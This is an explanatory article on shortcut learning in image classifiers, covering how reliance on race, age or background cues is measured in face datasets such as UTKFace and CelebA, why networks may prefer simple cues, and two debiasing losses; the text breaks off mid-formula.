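# Shortcut learning in vision models: reading gender from race cues and actions from the scene

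## What a shortcut is and how it is measured

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets its training examples right by using a cue that merely accompanies the correct answer. In the standard example, a classifier learns to label cows by detecting grass, because most photographs of cows show grass, and then fails on a cow standing on a beach. In images of people, a model may use skin tone or race to predict gender, or a swimming pool to predict an action.

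An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label. Its designers collect labelled images and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs agree with the labels. The designers do not specify what a cow looks like, so training relies only on the images and labels, and usually many different rules fit them.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules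 fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended rule, though people assume it is.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model can learn by which images they work on. Some rules do not even fit the training images. Others fit those images but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on new images of the same kind and fails only when the images change in some systematic way. The intended rule still works after that change.

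The usual test therefore misses shortcuts. A developer shuffles the collected images, sets some aside, trains on the rest and scores the model on the ones set aside. Shuffling makes the held-out images resemble the training images in every respect, including which corners the stars are in, so a model that goes by shape and one that goes by location get the same score. Delzer and Bender (2026) likewise criticize current practice in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, because accuracy stays high through model selection and final evaluation and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Telling the rules apart takes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. The shift must also make the two rules give different answers. Blurring every picture slightly would not, because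 the stars would stay in their corners.

The vocabulary comes largely from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). The target attribute is the property the model should recognise, such as gender. A bias attribute is another property that nearly determines the target in the training data, and that a model could use for an unintended rule. Examples that the unintended rule gets right are called bias-aligned, and those it gets wrong are called bias-conflicting. The link between the two attributes in the data is a spurious correlation. A model has a shortcut only when it bases its decisions on that link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) builds its taxonomy on this difference.

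They also separate links by origin. A link is world-induced if a perfect random sample of the world would still contain it, as with waterbirds, which spend more time on water than landbirds do. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the link is sampling-induced, because it comes from how someone gathered the pictures. Women make up roughly half of every racial group, so a link between gender and race in a dataset is sampling-induced, and better collection can remove it. The link between swimming and water is world-induced because people mostly swim in water, so more footage of swimming will also contain more water.

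### When a link counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect causation, and Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, start their survey from that sense. Most machine-learning researchers mean something else. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and found a causal notion in only 12 of them. In 44% of the papers the trouble with a spurious link was that it fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

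A link can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The range of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable and would help predict tides. It is also a stable fact that most nurses are women, yet an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman still attracts criticism because people do not want that link reproduced. Bell and Wang point out that no link holds in every possible dataset. Even failure on new data, which sounds like the most objective criterion, therefore depends on a judgment about which new data matter, and the papers rarely specify this.

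Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that the background is spurious if the aim is to sort birds by their features, but relevant if the aim is to sort them by habitat. Similarly, in video, a pool is good evidence for a search tool that should return footage likely to show swimming, but it doesn't help a system that must distinguish whether the person in the pool is swimming or drowning.

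Race is a clearer example of a shortcut when a model predicts gender, because race is not part of what gender means. In medicine, it can be harder to tell whether an attribute is a shortcut. Melanoma, for example, is more common in people with lighter skin, so a diagnostic model that ignored skin tone might be less accurate. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a sensitive attribute as a shortcut only if its influence makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

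### What the different accuracies measure

A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of faces, 500 of women and 500 of men. Gender in such datasets is a binary label, usually assigned by onlookers or inferred, and it may differ from a person's own identity. Suppose 450 of the women and 50 of the men belong to group A, and everyone else belongs to group B. A classifier that uses only the group, labeling everyone in A a woman and everyone in B a man, gets 900 faces right and will score about 90% on new photographs from the same source. A classifier that uses the face to predict gender, and is wrong for 10% of the faces in each group, also scores 90%.

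The share of bias-aligned faces in the test separates them. If *p* is that share, *a* is a classifier's accuracy on bias-aligned faces and *c* is its accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, its overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. For the group-reader, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, so its score is *p*, which is 90% on similar data, 50% on a balanced test and 10% if the link is reversed.

Real models tend to fall between the two, so the table also includes a hypothetical classifier that uses both kinds of cue. It correctly classifies 98% of the bias-aligned faces, 80% of the men from group A and 40% of the women from group B.

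| Test | Reads only the group | Reads the face, 10% errors | Uses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar data (90% bias-aligned) | 90% | 90% | 94.2% |
| All four combinations equally common (unbiased accuracy) | 50% | 90% | 79% |
| Bias-conflicting faces only (bias-conflicting accuracy) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| The combination with the lowest score (worst-group accuracy) | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Link reversed (10% bias-aligned) | 10% | 90% | 63.8% |

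The mixed classifier is more accurate on similar data, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick it over the one that reads faces properly. Random guessing would get half of the bias-conflicting faces right, so scores far below half, like the zeros in the first column, mean that the classifier is relying on a cue that leads to the wrong answer for those faces.

With two labels, every error on a bias-conflicting face matches the cue, but with more labels some errors match neither the cue nor the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, therefore adds a shortcut rate, which is the share of all shifted trials in which the robot attempts the task suggested by the visual cue instead of the instructed one.

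*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, helped make worst-group accuracy a common measure. They trained a standard network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men (blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images). The network's accuracy on test images was 94.8% on average, but 41.1% for the worst combination of hair colour and gender.

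Rare combinations are also rare in the validation data, and Delzer and Bender found that this makes the measure unreliable for choosing between models. A validation set of 100 faces from the example above would include about five women from group B, so one mistake would change the model's accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

A more serious difficulty is that a low score on some group need not come from a shortcut. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists other possible causes, such as an attribute that is scarce in the training data or missing from it, or a label that is scarce. To check whether a shortcut was responsible, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, trained each model twice, once normally and once with small groups given more weight so that relying on the link between attribute and label no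 longer helped. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the labels of the worst group. The logarithm of the ratio between the two scores was 2.39 for CelebA, which suggests that the link explains much of the difficulty there. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, and −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. Yet normal training left accuracy almost as uneven across the NICO++ groups as across the Waterbirds groups.

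### Three ways to show that a model uses a cue

The easiest way to measure a shortcut is to group the test images by the suspected cue and compare error rates. This shows which groups are misclassified most often, which may be all that a regulator or a user needs to know, but it does not show why. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, point out that other properties vary along with the one of interest. In a well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits, for instance, hair length is correlated with skin tone, so a classifier that misclassifies women because of their short hair can seem to misclassify them because of their dark skin.

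A network can encode an attribute such as age or race without relying on it, a distinction made in several works, including *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Training a small add-on to read the attribute from the network's internal activity therefore doesn't show that the network relies on it. Brown and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, some on data in which age and disease were strongly correlated and some on balanced data. They then compared models from which age was equally easy to read. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of the patient's life in the models trained on the correlated data, and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data.

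Although their skin-disease model showed signs of a shortcut based on age, the researchers concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause of its unfairness. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older people. But when the researchers made the model encode age more or less strongly, its fairness did not change in any systematic way.

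A stronger method is to change only the cue in the image, for example by darkening the skin or swapping the background, and check whether the model's output changes. If it does, the output depends on that change, at least for those images. The method cannot show where the dependence came from, and a null result for skin tone does not rule out dependence on hair.

It also depends on how well the images are edited. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated synthetic faces and found that lengthening a man's hair often added a beard too, while making a dark-skinned man look like a woman tended to add earrings. Newer tools have similar faults. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an existing method for making faces look older left dark patches on some women's chins, because age and beards are correlated in the pictures of men.

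One remedy is a control edit, which redraws an image without changing its content to measure how much the editing itself affects a model's answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used the same editing model to redraw 500 images this way. In one of the tested model's two answering modes, redrawing alone flipped 3.6% of the answers. Removing an object shifted the answers significantly more, so most of that effect came from the removal itself.

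The remaining method is to build two training sets that differ only in how strongly the cue is correlated with the label. The experimenter trains the same network on each and scores both on a balanced test, so any difference in score comes from the correlation. Nam and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, giving each digit a usual colour. A network trained without the correlation recognised 96.4% of digits in the balanced test. Accuracy was 77.6% when 95% of the training images had their usual colour, 50.3% when 99% did, and 35.3% when 99.5% did.

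Then they swapped the roles and asked the network to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue. Accuracy was 99.97% when digit and colour were correlated and 100% when they were not. The correlation was as strong as before but barely affected accuracy, because colour is easier to learn than the digit. A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but each case has to be tested to see whether the network uses it.

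Such experiments give the best available evidence that a given kind of training produces a given kind of shortcut, but they cover only the networks the experimenter trained. If a gender classifier relies on race after training on faces where race and gender nearly always go together, the experiment shows the effect of such data. A company's classifier, trained on other photographs, may make mistakes for different reasons.

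## Which cue a network picks when gender, age and race predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained deep neural networks (DNNs) on images in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly, then checked which cue the networks relied on. They did not choose one cue as the right one and make the other slightly less reliable, as researchers had in the coloured-digit experiments. In one experiment the images were faces and the cues were race, gender and age. If a developer had meant the label as gender, a network that relied on race would have learned a shortcut.

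### Training images on which every cue agrees

Suppose pictures of simple objects vary in size, shape and colour, with three values of each, giving 27 combinations. The training set contains only three of them: small red squares with label 1, medium green triangles with label 2 and large blue ellipses with label 3. A network can label all of these correctly using size, shape or colour alone. A small blue triangle shows which one it uses, because the network will answer 1 if it uses size, 2 if it uses shape and 3 if it uses colour.

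Scimeca and colleagues call this training set diagonal because its combinations lie on the diagonal of a grid of all possible combinations. The other combinations, called off-diagonal, appear only in the test. Unlike a training set with a 90% link between race and gender, a diagonal set contains no faces that break the link.

To score a network *f*, they test it on all the combinations in equal proportion, once for each cue. With *K* cues of *L* values each there are *L*ᴷ combinations, and the unbiased accuracy for cue *k* is

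accₖ(*f*) = (1/*L*ᴷ) Σ Pr[*f*(*X*) = *i*ₖ]

The sum runs over all the combinations, *X* is an image of one of them, and *i*ₖ is the value of cue *k* in that image. (The paper prints a small *k* in the exponent, which must be a slip, because the number of combinations depends on the number of cues.) Scoring a different cue changes which answer counts as correct but not the network's answers, so no network can score 100% for two cues. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/*L* for every other cue, because the other cue's value matches the colour's in one combination out of *L*.

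Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The face experiment had three cues of two values each, which makes eight combinations, two of them on the diagonal. All three rules below get every diagonal face right, and the formula gives these scores for them:

| Rule | Ethnicity | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go by ethnicity alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go by the label that at least two of the three cues indicate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
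| Go by another feature that is unrelated to all three cues in off-diagonal faces | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The off-diagonal test shows which cue a network follows when the cues disagree, but it does not measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes the same limit for a similar test, in which a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

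### The sprites and the faces

The simpler of the two datasets was DSprites, which consists of images of small geometric figures on a black background. It contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, or 737,280 images. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours (white, red, green and blue), for a total of 2,949,120. They also merged orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. The cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values of each.

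The faces came from UTKFace, a dataset of photographs from the internet labelled by age, gender and race. Scimeca and colleagues report 33,488 images, while AICIP, the research group that released the dataset, reports over 20,000. Age runs from 0 to 116, gender is male or female, and race (which Scimeca and colleagues call ethnicity) is White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others", which includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. According to AICIP, an algorithm called DEX estimated the labels and a human annotator checked them, so they record apparent age, gender and race. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015), in *IMDB-WIKI*, had built DEX to estimate how old a person looks from a single photograph.

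The way AICIP collected UTKFace's pictures may also have made race easier to recognise than in everyday photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), who introduced the rival dataset FairFace, list UTKFace's sources as the web and two older face collections, MORPH and CACD. They warn that web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces.

Since gender has two values in UTKFace, the other cues had to have two as well. Scimeca and colleagues divided age into two ranges of equal size and used two of the five ethnicity classes.

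The researchers trained three kinds of network on both datasets. The first was a plain feedforward network with five hidden layers. The second was ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network that builds up its answer from small local patterns. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. All three were small by today's standards and started from random settings, whereas many current vision models start from a network already trained on a very large dataset. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with different random starts.

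### Colour came first on the sprites, ethnicity on the faces

On the sprites, all three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the vision transformer scored about 33.3% for each of the other cues, the score expected from a network that used only colour. ResNet20 also used the other cues to some extent, scale the most, then shape, then orientation.

No cue dominated to that extent on the faces, but all three kinds of network favored ethnicity, then gender, then age. The feedforward network's scores varied more between runs, but the order stayed the same. When the researchers let the leading cue vary at random instead of predicting the label, the networks relied most on the next one, which was scale for the sprites and gender for the faces.

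The networks labelled new diagonal faces correctly about 100% of the time, which was higher than the score for any single cue. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. They may well have, since faces differ in many ways that UTKFace does not record. But a network that combined the three labelled cues, as the majority rule in the table above does, could also get every diagonal face right without scoring 100% for any of them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. A single visible feature can produce such a combination; a beard, for example, indicates both a man and an adult.

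Because three very different designs favored the cues in the same order, the researchers attribute the order to the cues and not to the architecture. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reports that the same three families of network differ in how susceptible they are to shortcuts. Both findings can be true, since on the sprites ResNet20 relied most on the same cue as the other two networks, but less exclusively.

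### Why simple cues might win

Scimeca and colleagues base their explanation on a network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each complete setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. At many of these points, the network fits the diagonal training set perfectly. At some of them it relies on colour, and at others on orientation. No point belongs to both groups, because no network can score 100% for two cues. If the colour group is much larger, training that starts from a random point will usually end in it.

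Training on the diagonal set almost always produces networks that rely on the preferred cue. To get networks that relied on each cue for comparison, the researchers trained on all combinations of cue values, with labels that followed only one cue. They then shifted each network's parameters in random directions and measured how quickly the error on the diagonal set rose. It rose slowly for networks that relied on colour and steeply for those that relied on orientation. The differences were milder among the face networks, where the error rose slightly more slowly for ethnicity than for age.

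They also estimated each solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to the same cue. They shifted a solution's parameters, retrained the network on the diagonal set for 50 passes, and noted how large the shift had to be before the network stopped relying on its original cue. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. Those that relied on shape, scale or orientation switched to colour more often as the shift grew. On faces, the retrained networks did not settle on a clear cue within 50 passes, so that comparison is less conclusive.

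Another comparison used curves through parameter space that join two solutions and fit the diagonal set at every point. On a curve from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network relied on colour until close to the orientation end. On a curve from an ethnicity solution to a gender solution, it relied on ethnicity for more of the curve than on gender. These results agree with the proposed explanation but are weak evidence for it, because a single curve passes through very little of such a high-dimensional space.

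According to the paper, one group of solutions is larger because its cue is simpler. The formal measure behind this claim is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No procedure can calculate it in general, so the researchers instead used the number of parameters in the smallest network that could memorise a cue. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths to label the sprites by one cue, and looked for the smallest that made errors on less than 1% of the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even a network with 273,000 was not enough.

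A result from algorithmic information theory then connects simplicity to the size of the group. If *p*(*f*) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce the function *f*, and *C*(*f*) is the complexity of that function, then approximately

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aC*(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* is positive and neither constant depends on *f*. With *a* equal to 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling 1,024 times lower. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random settings, which leaves room for simple ones to be common. On this account, a rule based on colour takes up more of the space than one based on orientation, and training finds it more often.

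However, the bound is only an upper limit, and a simple function can fall far below it. The parameter counts also can't be used in the formula, because they are not lengths in bits. Finally, the complexity measure overlaps with what it is supposed to explain. The size of the smallest ResNet20 that can be trained to fit a cue partly reflects how easily a ResNet20 learns that cue, so it is unsurprising that the same kind of network relies more on cues with low values.

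The different measures also disagree in places:

| Measure | Sprites | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order in which networks relied on the cues | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Basin of attraction, widest first | Colour, shape, scale, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Steepness around the solutions | Orientation steepest | Gender steepest |
| Parameters needed to memorise the cue, fewest first | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Not estimated |

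Scale and shape swap positions between the first two rows, although shape needed almost four times as many parameters as scale. On the faces, gender solutions were steeper than age solutions even though the networks preferred gender to age. Colour is consistently at one end and orientation at the other, but the account does not reliably predict the order of the cues in between. For faces, the account is an extrapolation, because Scimeca and colleagues never measured whether ethnicity is simpler than gender or age.

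### Later tests of the explanation

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a later paper by other researchers, supports the step in this argument that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, at least for networks whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. In those networks, the bias held for many ways of choosing the random parameters.

It is less certain that training finds the most common solutions. If abundance alone determined the result, gradient descent, the usual training method, would give about the same result as drawing parameters at random until a setting fits the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two methods in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small networks whose parameters could take only two values. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing and estimated how accurate the most common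 perfectly fitting settings were on new images. Gradient descent was more accurate, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Abundance therefore seems to explain more when data are plentiful, while the training method itself matters when there are few images. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for the choice between two cues.

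Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the complexity of cues to predict how a network's choice between them depends on the amount of training data. In their theory, a network favours the rule with the smallest total number of bits, counting those needed to describe the rule and those added by each example it predicts poorly. A simple but unreliable cue has the smallest total when the training set is small, and a complex but more reliable one has a smaller total once there are enough examples. Networks trained on coloured digits changed cues in line with this prediction. On a diagonal set, every cue is perfectly reliable, so the examples add the same number of bits whichever cue the network uses. If the theory is right, the network should pick the simplest cue however many such images a developer collects.

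*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, instead attributes the preference to how easily a network can extract a feature from the image. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributes it to how much of the variation among the images the feature accounts for. Both also predict that a network would prefer colour on the sprites, so the sprite results do not favour the complexity explanation over these alternatives.

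Repeat experiments support the order of the cues better than the explanation for it, though they share a first author with the original study. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 copies of a larger convolutional network, ResNet-18, on each diagonal set. All 100 trained on the sprites scored highest for colour, and all 100 trained on the faces scored highest for ethnicity. The face networks averaged 93.1% accuracy on new diagonal faces, compared with 100% in the original study. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rankings, with 92.0% accuracy on the diagonal faces. It lists 23,708 images in UTKFace, of which only 1,634 were in the diagonal training set.

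Both papers were mainly about debiasing, but the method they tested also gives more evidence about the order in which networks favor the cues. The researchers added a training term that rewarded the 100 networks for disagreeing with one another on images outside the diagonal. In a version with real faces, 38 networks stopped relying most on ethnicity. Of these, 36 switched to gender and two to age, as the original order would suggest. In a version with computer-generated faces, more networks switched to age (25) than to gender (21), but average accuracy on diagonal faces had fallen to 58.8%, not far above guessing.

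### Whether the cue is skin tone

From the face results, Scimeca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that networks are "drawn to utilizing skin color". They reasoned by analogy with the sprites, where the networks had preferred colour. On the faces, the networks preferred ethnicity, which correlates with skin colour. But the experiment used ethnicity labels and did not alter skin colour. It therefore shows only that the networks relied on something that differs between the two ethnicity classes, which could be skin tone or another feature.

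*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes the same problem in face recognition research, where comparisons between African American and Caucasian faces mix the effect of skin tone with those of face shape and hairstyle. The usefulness of skin tone also depends on which two classes the networks had to separate. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour in their own photographs and found that it varied greatly within groups and with the lighting. It gave no information for distinguishing many groups, including East Asian and White people, so a network trained on White and Asian faces would have had to use another cue.

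The way the photographs were taken may have supplied another cue. MORPH, one of UTKFace's sources, has 81,100 images of African American faces and 46,217 of Caucasian faces in the version that *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) used. CACD, another source, consists of celebrity photographs. If UTKFace took many of its Black faces from MORPH and many of its White faces from elsewhere, differences in cameras and lighting would correlate with ethnicity, and a network could use those differences without using skin at all.

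The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in the later of the two 2023 papers, using the CelebA collection of celebrity portraits. The two cues were whether a portrait was labelled "pale skin" and whether it was labelled "oval face". All 100 networks scored higher for pale skin. This is better evidence than the ethnicity result, because the label at least refers to skin. But the only other cue was face shape, and people may well disagree about which faces are oval. Lighting and exposure also affect how pale someone looks in a photograph, and again nobody changed the skin in an image.

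Removing the colour from the photographs would not be enough to test whether the networks rely on skin tone, because a greyscale picture still shows whether skin is light or dark. *What's color got to do with it?* tested face-recognition systems trained in colour on colour and greyscale versions of the same faces and found no consistent difference in accuracy, but recognising a person is a different task from sorting faces by a label. A decisive test would take networks trained on the diagonal faces and alter only the skin tone in the test images.

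## Gender classifiers trained on faces where gender and race go together

In the equal-cue experiment, gender, race and age each matched the label of every training face, so none was the right answer. A more common design makes gender the target attribute and keeps a minority of training faces that break its link with race. A network that relies on race misclassifies those faces, so learning gender itself further reduces its training error. Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, used this design to test two debiasing methods, which are meant to stop a model from using the bias attribute.

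Hong and Yang started from UTKFace, the face dataset of the equal-cue experiment, and removed photographs until about nine faces in ten had the intended pairing of gender with race or age. In the race version, the training set had 4,354 images of white men and 5,344 of non-white women, but only 969 of white women or non-white men. The age version linked gender to being an adult or a child, with 8,229 images of men and 1,346 of girls, but only 956 of women or boys. According to their appendix, they counted people as adults from the age of 20 and as children up to the age of 10, so nobody aged 11 to 19 appears.

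The network was a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The face images were only 64 × 64 pixels. In each of three runs, Hong and Yang kept the version of the network with the highest unbiased accuracy on a validation set. A developer with only the biased photographs could not do this, so the scores, including those for ordinary training, are probably somewhat higher than that developer would get.

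### Race was a partial shortcut

With race as the bias attribute, ordinary training gave an unbiased accuracy of 87.4% and an accuracy of 79.1% on bias-conflicting faces (white women and non-white men). If the unbiased figure is the mean of the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting figures, the network's accuracy on bias-aligned faces (white men and non-white women) was 2 × 87.4 − 79.1 = 95.7%. It therefore mislabelled about 4% of bias-aligned faces and 21% of bias-conflicting ones. A classifier that used race alone would have mislabelled none of the first group and all of the second, for an unbiased accuracy of 50%, so the network mostly used gender cues, though race affected some of its predictions.

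*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues) later reached 93.3% accuracy on this benchmark's bias-conflicting faces, those of white women and non-white men, by using a different training method. So at least 14 percentage points of the error under ordinary training came from the training method rather than from these faces being harder to classify.

The network did well on non-white women because the training set linked being non-white with being female. Audits of commercial gender classifiers found the most errors on darker-skinned women, so a link in this direction cannot have caused those errors.

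### Age did more damage

With age as the bias attribute, unbiased accuracy was 72.3% and bias-conflicting accuracy was 46.5%, which implies 98.1% on bias-aligned faces. The 46.5% is an average of two very different results, although it is close to what guessing would give. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the pairing and reported nearly the same averages (72.2% and 45.7%), along with a worst-group accuracy of 6.5%. Only boys and adult women conflict with the pairing, so if one of these groups scored 6.5%, the other scored about 85%.

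Hong and Yang's table of training counts probably swaps the numbers for adult women and boys. It lists 134 women and 822 boys, which makes adult women seem to be the failing group. The paper gives the link between age and gender as *p*(*y*|*b*) = 0.9, meaning that 90% of each age group has the usual gender. With the printed counts, 98% of the adults would be male but only 62% of the children would be female. Swapping the two numbers makes both shares 91%, and the same swap does so in the race version.

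The scores also fit the swap, assuming Wang and colleagues built their training set the same way. If adult women were the failing group, the network would have told boys from girls with over 90% accuracy in tiny photographs, while doing little better than chance on adults. The network much more likely recognised gender in most adults and labelled nearly every child a girl. If so, it relied on age mainly where gender was hard to see.

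### Why the order of the cues reversed

In the equal-cue experiment, networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. Going by that order, a link with race should harm a gender classifier more than a link with age does, but Hong and Yang found the opposite. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, followed their way of building the training sets and also swapped the roles of target and bias. Ordinary training gave these results:

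| Target attribute | Bias attribute | Unbiased accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Race | 88.7% |
| Race | Gender | 77.7% |
| Gender | Age | 74.1% |
| Age | Gender | 92.0% |

If a low score simply meant that the bias attribute was the stronger cue, the scores would rank age above gender and gender above race, the reverse of the equal-cue order.

The biggest difference is probably in the age classes. Scimeca and colleagues divided the ages into two ranges of equal size, whereas Hong and Yang compared small children with adults and left out everyone in between. Hong and Yang's split made age a much easier cue, because a toddler is easy to tell from a 40-year-old. It also made gender harder to predict, because half of a balanced test set then consists of children aged 10 or under.

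Age became a stronger cue for gender than race did. The gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy was 52 points when age was the bias for gender and 17 points when race was. Wang and colleagues also used age as the bias for race, and the gap calculated from their figures is 34 points.

The race classes also differed. The equal-cue experiment used two of UTKFace's five ethnicity classes, while these later experiments compared white people with the other four groups combined. No single feature, including dark skin, distinguishes all four groups from white people, which makes race a weaker cue for gender and a harder label to predict.

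Part of the reversal comes from comparing scores on different targets, since a hard target gets a low score even without a shortcut. None of these studies reports results for the same network trained without the link, which would show how hard each target is. The best scores reached with debiasing give a rough idea, because they are a lower bound on what is achievable. For gender, they are about 92% with the race link and 81% with the age link. Most of the gap between 88.7% and 74.1% in the table therefore seems to come from the harder test rather than heavier use of a shortcut.

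The strength of the link between gender and ethnicity also matters. On a diagonal training set, a network can classify every face correctly by ethnicity alone, but here that would misclassify the 969 bias-conflicting faces. Gender is therefore the more reliable cue, even if ethnicity is the simpler one. This agrees with the theory of Marty and colleagues, in which a network gives up a simple cue for a more reliable one once it has enough examples.

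These networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the original equal-cue networks started from random weights. Pretraining may have supplied features that help classify gender, such as those that respond to hair, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

Both sets of results can therefore be right. Each order holds for the particular classes and training set used, and neither shows that race is generally a stronger or weaker cue than gender.

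### Two remedies that use race labels

Both of Hong and Yang's methods require a race or age-group label for everyone in the training set, but the finished classifier can be used without those labels.

The bias-contrastive loss works on the network's internal description of each face, a list of numbers *z* scaled to length 1. The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ is large when the network describes faces *i* and *j* similarly. For each face *i*, let *J*(*i*) be the faces in the current batch with the same gender but a different race. The loss is

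*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ (1/|*J*(*i*)|) Σⱼ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / τ) ]

Here *j* runs over *J*(*i*), and *a* runs over every face in the batch except *i*. The batch holds two randomly altered copies of each of *N* photographs, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar faces. The fraction grows as face *i* becomes more similar to face *j* and less similar to the rest. Training therefore makes the description of a white woman resemble those of non-white women, so it contains less information about race.

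The denominator also contains other white women, so the loss pushes the descriptions of white women apart. To counter this, Hong and Yang add the ordinary classification loss, which rewards the same answer for all women. They also draw bias-conflicting faces up to ten times as often for the contrastive loss, because most batches would otherwise contain very few of them.

The bias-balanced loss leaves the descriptions alone and corrects the network's output. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of gender *y* for an image *x* of a person from group *b* is

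*p*(*y*|*x*, *b*) = *p*(*x*|*y*, *b*) *p*(*y*|*b*) / *p*(*x*|*b*)

If white women look the same in the biased training set as in a balanced one, and likewise for the other combinations of race and gender, the first factor is equal in both sets. The denominator is the same for both genders, so it does not affect which is more likely. The only relevant difference is *p*(*y*|*b*), which is 0.9 or 0.1 in the biased set and 0.5 in the balanced one. Multiplying the balanced prediction for each gender by *p*(*y*|*b*) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the right prediction for the biased set.

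A classifier computes a score *η*(*y*) for each label before turning the scores into probabilities, and multiplying a probability corresponds to adding a logarithm to its score. During training, the method therefore uses

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*η*(*y*) + log *p*(*y*|*b*)) / Σ exp(*η*(*y*′) + log *p*(*y*′|*b*))

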